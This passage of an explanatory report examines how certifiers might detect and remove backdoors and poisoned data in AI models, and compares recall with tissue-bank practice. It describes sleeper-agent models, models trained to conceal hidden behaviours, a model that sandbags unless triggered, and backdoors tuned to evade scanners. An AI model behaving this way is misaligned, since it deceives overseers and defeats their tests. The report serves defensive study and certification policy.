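Anomaly detection flags examples that differ from the rest. One common measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly, as with gibberish. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a test of perplexity filtering on three poisoned datasets, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. The filter caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one dataset and none in the other two.

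The poisoned examples were easier to predict than the clean ones. A filter for unusually predictable text would have done much better on two of the three datasets, but an attacker who learned of the change could write less predictable text.

Reading examples for quality doesn't solve the problem either. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports on three anomaly detectors and a language model that judged each example. Most configurations found no poisoned examples, because the attackers had written ordinary, relevant questions and answers.

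In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor and 100 did not. A filter would have to remove 60% of the poisoned documents to reduce 250 to 100. The perplexity filter's best result was far below that, though it was tested against different attacks.

### Reading a sample

A certifier could instead pay people to read part of a dataset closely. All the inputs in this example are invented. A dataset has N = 100 million documents, of which b = 250 are poisoned, and reviewers read n documents chosen at random. The chance that they see at least one poisoned document is about

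P = 1 − (1 − b/N)^n

A sample of 10,000 documents has about a 2.5% chance of containing at least one poisoned document. Raising that chance to 95% would require a sample of about 1.2 million. At one minute per document, reading them would take one person 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. If reviewers recognised only half of the poisoned documents they read, they would need to read about 2.4 million to have the same chance of finding one.

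Sampling is far better at finding the bad examples that cause emergent misalignment than at finding deliberate poisoning, because those bad examples make up a large share of the data. If a quarter of the answers in a fine-tuning set are wrong, a random sample of 20 has a 99.7% chance of including at least one wrong answer. A certifier could therefore use small samples to check the general quality of a contractor's data, but not to rule out deliberate poisoning.

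### Searching a model for its trigger

A certifier that receives only a checkpoint can't inspect the training data. Trying out the model may not reveal a backdoor, because a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears.

In the best-known demonstration, "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to behave well until they saw a trigger, and the hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that training on adversarial prompts sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they appeared safe in evaluation but still misbehaved when they saw the real trigger.

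Researchers have since learned that these backdoors often leave traces. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, used two of them. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, and a trigger changes how the model processes the rest of the prompt. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. The output often includes memorised training examples.
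2. It searches the output for strings that keep recurring.
3. It places each candidate string in front of ordinary prompts and gives it a score.
4. It tries out the ten best candidates and raises an alarm if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

The score in the third step is an average over several prompts of

L = γA + δH + ζD

A is the model's attention to the candidate while it processes the prompt, H is mainly its uncertainty about what to write, and D is how likely it still is to give its usual answer. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts. A real trigger tends to make all three terms low, because the output then depends little on the prompt and the model writes something unusual with little uncertainty.

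The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models that had learned to print a fixed sentence, and five of the six that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

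The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token of a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. An attacker could prevent this by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

The method also looks only for a fixed phrase, and it depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found only weak evidence of memorisation in its own backdoored model. The final step also needs a way to measure the bad behaviour. The Microsoft team built one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, so a certifier worried about an agent that downloads malware would need to build a third.

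Triggers based on meaning are harder to find. A model might misbehave whenever the prompt implies that the year is 2028, whatever the wording. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes methods that recovered such triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Reading a model's activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt. A linear probe is a simple formula that uses them to sort prompts into two groups, such as those that trigger a backdoor and those that don't.

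Researchers often report a probe's accuracy as an AUC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an AUC above 0.99 for probes on sleeper-agent models, even when the examples used to build the probes did not contain the trigger.

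The largest public test programme for backdoor detection, TrojAI, had similar results. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started it in 2019, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helped run the tests. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes probes with an average AUC of 0.935. The average was 0.998 for backdoors that acted immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 for those that could act at any later point in the text.

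Probes are more useful for monitoring than for certification. The TrojAI probes were trained on examples containing the trigger, which a certifier would not have. Even a probe built without the trigger can detect a backdoor only when a prompt activates it. A certifier might never enter such a prompt, but a deployer could run the probe continuously on real users' prompts.

Probes may not help repair a model either. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that probes detected known triggers almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. But the internal features that signalled a trigger did not always control what the model did next, so switching them off could leave the backdoor working.

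Haselhorst and colleagues designed a method for an auditor who knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour. They train a trusted model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the trusted model never learns the hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and looks for those where they still differ:

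s(x) = Σ ‖h_trusted(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

Here h is a layer's activations for prompt x, and the sum runs over all layers. Prompts that are merely close to the trigger also score highly. One test model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user gushed about Harry Potter. According to the paper, even a plain statement about Hogwarts can stand out, so an auditor would know where to look.

The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts and scored how close the relevant ones came to the top, with 1 being a perfect ranking. The method scored 0.91 on a model with a secret phrase that disabled its safety training and 0.40 on a sleeper agent, compared with 0.31 and 0.17 for a random order. When they trained a model to evade the method, the model's backdoor became weaker. Someone still has to read the top-ranked prompts and decide whether they point to a backdoor.

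### Looking for traces in the weights

Weight analysis can avoid running the suspect model altogether. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the weights of the original model from those of the fine-tuned one. For every token in the vocabulary, the method measures how strongly the difference acts on that token, and then compares the result with ordinary fine-tunes of the same original:

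z = (score in the suspect − average score in clean fine-tunes) / standard deviation in clean fine-tunes

In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the token with the highest z was part of the trigger. The models had only about 360 million parameters. The method also requires comparison with the correct parent model, so either the supplier must name it correctly or a lineage test must find it.

Khilar then attacked the method by training models to keep this score low. The method did not find the trigger in any of the eight models, and all eight backdoors still worked every time. An attacker who knew the test could therefore evade it without making the backdoor less reliable.

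Weight analysis also seems to work less well on larger models. Khilar cites a study in which its AUC fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with 7 billion. Reese and colleagues likewise found that it worked best on smaller models. They considered trigger reconstruction arguably more successful, especially as models grew, but it takes more computation.

Some attackers edit the weights directly instead of training on poisoned data. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes an attack that reprograms unused parts of a network, and two ways to detect it without the original model. Claude Opus 5.5, acting as an auditor, cleared 96 of 103 clean checkpoints but also cleared 47 of 114 altered ones. A purpose-built detector, tested on fewer checkpoints, missed three of 35 altered ones and wrongly flagged three of 31 clean ones. Its designers knew what traces this attack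 leaves, so the result is weak evidence that it would catch other attacks.

### Why good results may not last

TrojAI shows how much a detector's score depends on the backdoors in the test. In one round with language models, every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time, and the four best detectors all had a perfect AUC of 1. Reese and colleagues then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst result was close to guessing.

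Results were more reassuring in an earlier round on question answering, where the typical detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05 on unreliable backdoors. But a certifier can't assume that an attacker needs a backdoor to work every time. If thousands of people use an agent, a backdoor that works one time in ten could still do serious damage.

False alarms were also a persistent problem. Clean models can learn shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and these can look like planted triggers. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans", and an attacker may be able to exploit them too. An alarm about a clean model can therefore reveal a real flaw, but it doesn't show that the supplier did anything wrong.

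### Questioning the model

Behavioural auditing tests a model by questioning it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and the researchers had trained it not to disclose the behaviour. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version and then made ten guesses about what was wrong.

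With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of audits. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, another model wrote the openings of many texts, and the suspect model continued them outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined activations helped less. The best tools helped little with the hardest models to audit, which had learned their behaviour from examples and then had the stronger training against confessing it.

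These figures are generous because they allow ten guesses. Every model in the test had a hidden behaviour, so the study gives no false-alarm rate. However, Haiku 4.5 is well behind the strongest current models, and a better investigator might find more.

A more basic difficulty is that a model, unlike donated blood, may behave differently when it detects a test. The sleeper-agent experiments simulated this by using a word for deployment as the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues also examined a model that deliberately underperformed. It answered multiple-choice questions competently when the prompt contained its trigger, but otherwise did little better than chance. A certifier checking for dangerous knowledge might have passed that model because of its low score.

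A model that can distinguish tests from real use may behave well only in tests, so the certifier needs some reason to think that good behavior would continue in use. Misbehavior in a test is still strong evidence against the model. Realistic test prompts help, as does examining the weights and activations, which doesn't require trusting the model's answers.

### False alarms in a large collection

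Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when contamination is rare. In this example, which uses invented inputs, a website hosts 100,000 checkpoints, of which one in 1,000 has a backdoor. A certifier checks them all with a test that has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The last column assumes that the certifier rechecks every flagged checkpoint with a second, equally good test, and that the two tests make independent errors.

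| | One test | Flagged by both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored checkpoints caught | 90 | 81 |
| Backdoored checkpoints missed | 10 | 19 |
| Clean checkpoints flagged | 4,995 | About 250 |
| Share of flagged checkpoints with a backdoor | 1.8% | 24% |

With one test, only about one flagged checkpoint in 56 has a backdoor. A deployer with many similar models to choose from could avoid every flagged one, but a certifier would find it harder to refuse certificates to 4,995 suppliers whose models were clean.

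A pass is more informative, lowering the risk that a checkpoint has a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500. The second test removes most false alarms but misses more backdoors. The gain would be smaller in practice, because the same natural shortcuts may set off both detectors.

The share of backdoored checkpoints is unknown. The scan for malicious code in GGUF files found about one bad repository in 650,000. If backdoors were that rare, a collection of 100,000 checkpoints would probably contain none, and every alarm would be false. Certifiers should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, for example by testing whether the suspected trigger changes the model's behaviour.

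### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors may not solve the whole problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors can escape every efficient test, if certain standard cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe. A test is efficient if the computing it needs doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem.

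"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm hides a check for a digital signature inside the model. A customer who pays the firm learns how to change a few minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the application contains a valid signature and the model approves it. A tester who can only submit applications would have to forge a signature to find a case where the model misbehaves.

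This construction works for any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), but it hides the backdoor only from someone who can't see inside the model. The paper also describes backdoors that stay hidden from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. To plant one, the supplier follows the agreed training method and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The proofs for this second type cover two simple kinds of network, neither of which resembles a modern language model.

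*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the result to deeper networks. Its backdoor lets the supplier change any input greatly while the model's output stays almost the same, which could make a security system miss something. Even with unlimited computing power, a tester could hardly tell backdoored models from honest ones. If the first layer reduces n input numbers to m, the tester's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), ignoring smaller factors.

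Their proof requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers to roughly preserve differences between inputs, and the inputs to be whole numbers within a limited range. Language models usually learn their first layer, so they don't meet the first condition. Bogdanov and colleagues mention other work that extends undetectable backdoors to language models, but they consider it far from practical.

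They also describe a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn had pointed out to them. Someone without the secret key can alter inputs at least as effectively as the key's owner, so the backdoor gives the owner no advantage.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more hopeful answer for poisoned data. If poisoned examples can teach a model to recognise a trigger, the same number of examples can teach a defender's model to recognise it, so an attacker cannot use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and defeated a defender with enough examples.

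That condition is serious because a certifier usually has no examples of the trigger before deployment. Kaneko's proof is about working out the trigger rule from such examples, and it doesn't show that a certifier can tell whether a backdoor exists. Still, it suggests that a malicious supplier of weights is a harder problem than poisoned web text. The supplier can write a secret into the weights directly, while someone who poisons a web page has to rely on the developer's training to put it there.

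### Removing a defect without finding it

Irradiating a bone graft can kill germs that nobody has detected. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) asked whether backdoors could similarly be removed from models without being detected first.

Their method builds on an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose someone has rigged a calculator to give a wrong answer to 4 + 9. The user picks a random number, say 6, and asks for 4 + 6 and 9 − 6. The calculator gives 10 and 3. The user then asks for 10 + 3 and gets 13, the correct answer, without entering the rigged sum.

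If the calculator is wrong on a random 15% of questions, all three answers will be right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats the process with different random numbers, the most common result quickly becomes very reliable, and the user doesn't need to know which sums were wrong.

The researchers proved that related methods remove backdoors from models for some narrow kinds of task, such as predicting a quantity that is a nearly linear function of the inputs. A request to write a contract can't be split into random pieces the way a sum can, so these proofs don't yet help with language models.

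The 2022 paper discusses simpler remedies. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker changes the input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design around it. A certifier could also supply the random numbers for training, which would prevent a supplier from hiding a backdoor in them. The certifier would have to do this before training began, so it can't help with a finished checkpoint.

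Practical methods for removing backdoors from language models have had mixed results. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a form of adversarial training that improved removal without requiring knowledge of the trigger. But in Khilar's experiments, the backdoors still worked 99% of the time after one pass of training on clean data. Reese and colleagues conclude that removal methods can reduce the threat but can't guarantee that a model is clean. A certifier should therefore retest a treated model and avoid calling it free of backdoors.

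### The missing test kit

A tissue bank uses donor tests that the FDA has licensed, approved or cleared, and a certified laboratory runs them. AI appears to have no equivalent of either. A company can download a research scanner and run it, but no regulator has checked the scanner's error rates or the company's ability to use it.

TrojAI came closest to a trial of such tests. Research teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, and NIST ran them on models the teams had not seen, which made it harder to tune a detector to the answers. But the programme compared research tools and did not approve any for commercial use. It has ended, and it left models with more than about 7 billion parameters largely untested. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated team or a certification body test models before critical use.

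An approval scheme could start with NIST's hidden test models and add people whose job is to defeat each detector, as Khilar did. Approval would have to be narrow, because TrojAI's detectors were often sensitive to details such as how fast a model had learned during training, so a good result on one family of models might not apply to another. A detector's label could list the model families, sizes and kinds of backdoor for which its error rates are known, much as a donor test's label lists the specimens a laboratory may use.

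Approval would also need to expire, because attackers can keep adjusting a backdoor until a published scanner misses it. A regulator could retest each detector against new attacks every few months and withdraw approval if its sensitivity had fallen. Until then, a clean scan is about as trustworthy as the unlicensed tuberculosis test Aziyo ran on its bone in 2023.

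## What becomes of the pooling ban and of recall once data are mixed into a model?

Because tissue banks may not mix tissue from different donors, one infected donor usually puts about 50 grafts at risk, and the bank can list them. In model training, any document can affect any of the weights, so no part of the finished checkpoint comes from a single supplier. A developer that discovers a bad dataset after training therefore cannot recall only the part of the model that came from it.

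### One bad source among many

If each of n suppliers has a chance p of delivering contaminated data, the chance that the mixture contains some contamination is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Number of suppliers | If each has a 0.1% chance | If each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% |

Fifty suppliers is a realistic number, since the 44 fine-tuning collections in the Data Provenance Initiative's audit combined about 42 datasets each. For a mixture of 50 to have only a 1% chance of contamination, each supplier's chance would have to be about one in 5,000.

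Pooling would do similar damage in a tissue bank. Suppose 50 donors supply 50 grafts each, and each donor has a 1% chance of carrying an infection. If the bank keeps the donors' tissue separate, an average of 25 of the 2,500 grafts come from an infected donor. If it mixes all the tissue, there is a 39% chance that all 2,500 grafts are exposed, which raises the average number exposed to about 990.

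The formula assumes that the suppliers are independent, so that contamination at one doesn't change the chance of contamination at the others. Suppliers that scrape the same websites or hire the same contractors aren't independent. In the extreme case, where all 50 copy from one source, the chance of contamination is only 1%, but if it happens, all 50 datasets are bad and replacing one supplier doesn't help. The formula also gives every supplier the same risk, while an attacker would look for the weakest. With 49 suppliers at 0.1% and one at 20%, the chance for the mixture is 24%, nearly all of it from that one supplier.

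These figures are for the presence of contaminated data, which may be too little to affect the model. But a developer can't count on a large mixture to dilute the poison, because extra clean data did not protect the models that Souly and colleagues trained.

### Keeping sources apart during training

A developer can get back some of the separation by training in stages and saving a checkpoint after each. If a source turns out to be bad, the developer reloads the last checkpoint from before that source came in and repeats the later stages without it. If a $100 million run has 20 equal stages, removing a source that appears only in stage 18 means repeating three stages, at a cost of $15 million. If the source was spread across all 20 stages, the developer has to start again.

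Storage costs little compared with training, but the order of the data is a harder problem. Developers usually shuffle their sources, because a model trained on them one after another tends to lose what it learned earlier. A reasonable compromise is to train on the least trusted data last. Fine-tuning data already come last, so a developer that finds bad contractor-written examples among them can usually go back to the base checkpoint and fine-tune again without them.

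Sharded training separates the data more strictly. The developer divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers, for example by majority vote. To remove a source, the developer retrains only the model that used it. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a version in 2021 that also saves checkpoints within each shard. It was 4.6 times as fast as retraining from scratch on shopping records and 2.5 times as fast on photographs of house numbers. On ImageNet, a larger and harder set of images, it was only 1.4 times as fast and slightly less accurate.

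Voting also limits the harm a bad source can do before anyone finds it. Suppose a developer divides the 50 suppliers into five shards of ten. If each supplier has a 1% chance of being contaminated, each shard has about a 10% chance. An attacker needs to control three of the five votes, and the chance that three or more shards are contaminated is about 0.8%, compared with a 39% chance of contamination for a single mixture. These figures again assume that the suppliers are independent.

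This approach has serious drawbacks for a language model. Each of the five models is trained on only a fifth of the data, and the deployer has to run all five for every answer. A majority vote works for deciding whether a loan application is sound, but it is awkward for a long piece of writing, because two good answers may have few words in common.

Adapters, such as the small corrections that LoRA adds to a model, take less compute. A developer can train one for each supplier and delete it if the supplier's data proves bad. The deletion is complete as long as nobody has trained further on top of the adapter, but it removes nothing from the base model, where most of the data is already mixed.

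FlexOlmo, a language model published in 2025 by the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, extends the idea to larger modules. Each data owner trains its own module alongside a shared public one, and a user can leave out any owner's module when running the model. Adding the owners' modules raised average scores by 41% over the public module alone. This is the most promising substitute for the pooling ban, though the data in the public module remain pooled, and the largest version, with 37 billion parameters, is small next to the largest current models.

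### Tracing an output back to its data

Data attribution leaves the mixture as it is and estimates which training documents contributed to a given output. A common approach uses influence functions, which approximate the effect of giving one document slightly more weight in training:

I = gᵀ H⁻¹ d

Here g measures how the model's error on the output would change with each weight, and d measures the same for the document. H describes how these effects interact across all the weights. A large positive score means the document made the output more likely. For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

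In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The following year, Chang and colleagues at Google ran a related method over a full training set of 160 billion tokens. The method was good at finding documents that changed the model's predictions, but an ordinary text search was better at finding passages that stated the relevant fact. Many models now train on trillions of tokens, so a full search would take far more computation.

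These attribution methods have trouble with poisoning. If 250 documents plant a backdoor, removing any one leaves 249, and the backdoor probably still works. Each document's score could therefore be low even though the group is responsible. An investigator also needs a bad output to start from, and a dormant backdoor doesn't produce one. Attribution is more useful after an incident, for narrowing down which supplier to investigate.

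### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

The best-documented attempt to recall a large dataset involved LAION-5B, which the nonprofit LAION built from Common Crawl's archive of the web. Each of its more than 5.85 billion entries paired a link to an image with a text description (LAION, 2023). The dataset didn't contain the images, so users downloaded them from the links. Developers used it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion.

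In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the dataset linked to images of child sexual abuse. His team at Stanford used several automatic methods, including comparison with hashes of known abuse images. They found 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside bodies validated 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*. The researchers reported the matches to the US clearinghouse for missing and exploited children without viewing the images, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed the matches where possible, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

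LAION had filtered the dataset before releasing it, but the filters missed these links. It withdrew the dataset on 19 December and urged everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect entries, but could not make them do so. LAION also complained that it had learned of the finding from the press only a day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. A certifier would need a private way for researchers to report contamination, so that a supplier can act before attackers know where to look.

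The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024, more than eight months later. LAION compared the dataset with 16.2 million hashes of known abuse images and links from child-protection organisations (LAION, 2024). It removed 2,236 links, about one entry in 2.6 million, including Stanford's 1,008. Many of the links were probably dead by then. The count covers only material the organisations already knew about, so it is not a full count of the illegal images.

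LAION also had to avoid publishing a guide to the illegal links, so it removed tens of millions of other entries at the same time, most of them for sexual or otherwise doubtful content. Anyone with an old copy can delete the entries missing from the new list without learning which few were illegal. About 5.5 billion entries remain.

Models already trained on LAION-5B were harder to deal with. The Stanford report recommended that image generators trained on it "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible", according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Its main concern was Stable Diffusion 1.5, which anyone could download for free. Runway, one of the companies behind the model, removed it from Hugging Face only around the time the cleaned dataset appeared.

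The removal did not reach existing copies. A November 2024 case study from Partnership on AI (2024) reported that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular way to make such images in dark-web communities devoted to child abuse. Some offenders had fine-tuned them further with LoRA on real abuse images.

It isn't clear how much the illegal training images contributed to this. The Stanford report said they probably had some influence, but that a model can also combine what it has learned separately about sex and about children. The same case study points to the model's training on explicit images of adults alongside ordinary images of children. Retraining on a dataset without the 2,236 links might therefore have left much of the ability in place. The cleaned dataset was good enough for new research, but it didn't change models already trained on the old one.

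### Making a model forget

Retraining without the bad data is the surest remedy, but a single training run for a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026). Machine unlearning tries to get a similar result by adjusting the finished weights. Many methods give the model further training to reduce

L = L_keep − λ L_forget

L_keep is the model's error on material it should still know, and L_forget is its error on the material to remove. Because of the minus sign, training makes the model worse at the unwanted material while keeping it good at the rest. λ sets the balance between these two aims.

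Researchers test these methods on standard benchmarks. One uses facts about invented authors, another uses Harry Potter books and news articles, and a third uses questions about dangerous subjects such as biological weapons. Many methods do well on them, but the 2026 evaluations give good reasons to doubt the scores:

- The knowledge may still be there. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that a model can pass the usual tests and still reveal the target when someone rephrases the question or asks it to play a role.
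- Unlearning can damage nearby knowledge. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* points out that a model can become much worse at safe topics close to the removed one while its score on a broad test of knowledge stays high. A model that has unlearned how to make a pathogen might also have become worse at ordinary microbiology.
- A little further training can bring the material back. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes several studies in which training on part of the removed data, or on related data, made the rest resurface.

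The best-known figure for this last problem comes from a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger, cited in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), in which such retraining achieved recovery rates above 88%. This suggests that unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge. Newer methods try to change only what is specific to the unwanted material and leave alone the internal patterns it shares with other text.

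How much this matters depends on who has the weights. If a developer keeps them on its own servers, outsiders can try adversarial prompts but can't retrain the model, so imperfect unlearning may still reduce the harm. If the weights are public, anyone can retrain the model and undo the unlearning. Unlearning also requires the developer to know what to remove, so it is better suited to a known set of private records than to poisoned documents that nobody has identified.

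When a model has been contaminated, the certifier should ask the supplier for a checkpoint from before the contamination or for retraining, and should not reinstate the certificate just because the supplier has run an unlearning method. If neither an earlier checkpoint nor retraining is possible, the certificate should state that the data was in the model and how the supplier tried to remove it.

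### Copies that nobody can call back

A tissue bank can call the hospitals that received a donor's grafts. But a developer that publishes weights usually doesn't know who has them, and anyone who downloads them can copy them and build new models from them.

Alibaba's Qwen family of open models shows how large the problem has become. Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen on its site in August 2026, while Alibaba claimed more than 300,000, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. Alibaba also distributes models on its own site, which may explain part of the gap. Google's models had 82,506 derivatives, according to Constellation Research.

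These totals are for whole families. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models, so each has about 330 derivatives on average, and the popular ones must have far more. The totals also omit the many models whose developers don't name the parent model.

Derivatives also appear quickly. In the first seven months of 2026, people published 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. In the 2023 tuberculosis outbreak, four days passed between the first report and the quarantine of the remaining bone. At that rate, people would publish 720 to 840 Qwen derivatives in four days.

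A recall notice sent only to direct users of the original model would reach only some of those affected. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced the 146 recorded derivatives of one IBM model, Granite 3.1, over five generations. Only 18 came directly from IBM's model; the makers of the other 128 started from someone else's version and might never see a notice from IBM. Models like these, at least two steps from an original, account for 7% of downloads on Hugging Face, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

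A recall of open weights can therefore do little more than stop new downloads and warn people. A hosting site could attach the warning to every descendant it can identify, including those found with lineage tests. Deployers' software could also check a public list of withdrawn hashes before loading a model. Fine-tuning changes the hash, so the list would have to include the hashes of descendants too.

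### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and some privacy laws, has made companies destroy models. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces the practice to the agency's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had taken Facebook users' data by deception.

That order was severe as written. The FTC's *FINAL ORDER* gave the company ten days from the order's effective date to delete the data and any algorithms that came from it "in whole or in part". Within the same ten days, the company had to give the FTC a sworn list of everyone with whom it had shared the data or anything made from it. Most later orders used similar wording.

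| Company | Date of order | What it had to delete | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 25 November 2019 | Facebook users' data and algorithms derived from it | Ten days, with sworn confirmation |
| Everalbum, a photo app | 6 May 2021 | Photos from closed accounts, and models built with users' photos | 90 days for the models |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and Kurbo | 3 March 2022 | Data taken from children without parental consent, and algorithms derived from it | $1.5 million penalty |
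| Ring, a camera maker | 16 June 2023 | Customers' recordings and models developed from them | Exception where deletion is technically infeasible |
| Edmodo, an education company | 27 June 2023 | Models built with unlawfully obtained data | |
| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | 26 February 2024 | Customers' images and face-recognition models derived from them | 45 days for the images, and 60 to tell third parties to delete theirs |
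| X-Mode, a location-data company | 11 April 2024 | Models built with specified data | |
| Avast, a security company | 26 June 2024 | Specified data and models based on it | |
| Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics, data brokers | 13 January 2025 | Similar to X-Mode | |

A summary by the law firm Mintz (2024) gives the Everalbum deadline, and HIPAA Journal gives the Rite Aid deadlines. The FTC did not go this far with Amazon. In 2023 it accused the company of unlawfully keeping children's voice recordings, but let it keep the models it had already trained on them. Amazon only had to stop using deleted recordings.

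Wilf-Townsend objects that the standard wording amounts to a "no bad bytes" rule. A company would have to destroy a model if any of its training data was unlawful, even if that data contributed nothing to the model's value or to any harm. He thinks the orders so far were plausibly proportionate, but the rule would be much harsher on a large model with many sources. In the earlier example, a developer with 50 suppliers would have a 39% chance of losing the whole model under this rule if each supplier had a 1% chance of including unlawful data.

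He proposes that courts consider how culpable the company was, who would suffer from the deletion and whether a milder remedy would work. This is a better rule for models than the one in the orders, and it would give developers a reason to want certified data, because a developer that had checked a supplier's certificate could argue that it was less culpable. The FDA has an easier decision when it orders a bank to destroy tissue, because the loss is limited to the grafts destroyed.

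The FTC may now be giving up deletion as a remedy. On 30 March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). The same day, the agency announced a settlement with OkCupid, a dating site that had given users' photos to the face-recognition company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement did not require any deletion.

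In April 2026, 12 years after the transfer, Clarifai nevertheless certified to the FTC that it had deleted the three million photos, and told a congresswoman's office that it had deleted any models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Clarifai did not say how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them.

Even a prompt order has limited reach once a company has published its model's weights. Rite Aid could identify the third parties that held its images and tell them to delete the images, but a company could not do the same with thousands of anonymous downloaders.

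### Keeping copies for later tests

Some parts of recall are easier for AI than for tissue. A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can withdraw it from every customer at once and replace it with an earlier checkpoint. Surgeons may have to operate again to remove a contaminated graft.

Digital copies are also exact and don't wear out. A tissue bank has only a limited amount of any donor specimen it keeps for future tests, and each test may use some up. A certifier can test a saved checkpoint as often as it likes, and several laboratories can work on identical copies at the same time. The certifier could run a backdoor scanner published in 2026 on a model from 2023, then use the hash to find the deployers that had recorded using that exact file.

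LAION's hashes show how useful such records can be. In early 2023, LAION computed hashes of the dataset's images to stop attackers from replacing the image behind a link with a poisoned one. A year later, it used the same hashes to search for abuse images without opening any suspect links. A supplier can delete images that are illegal to possess and keep their hashes.

An exact hash no longer matches once someone resizes or crops the image, so the Stanford team also used PhotoDNA, a tool that recognises altered copies. LAION used an older hash function, MD5. Attackers can now make two different files with the same MD5 hash, so certificates should use SHA-256.

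## Which rules and auditors for AI suppliers exist, and what do they leave out?

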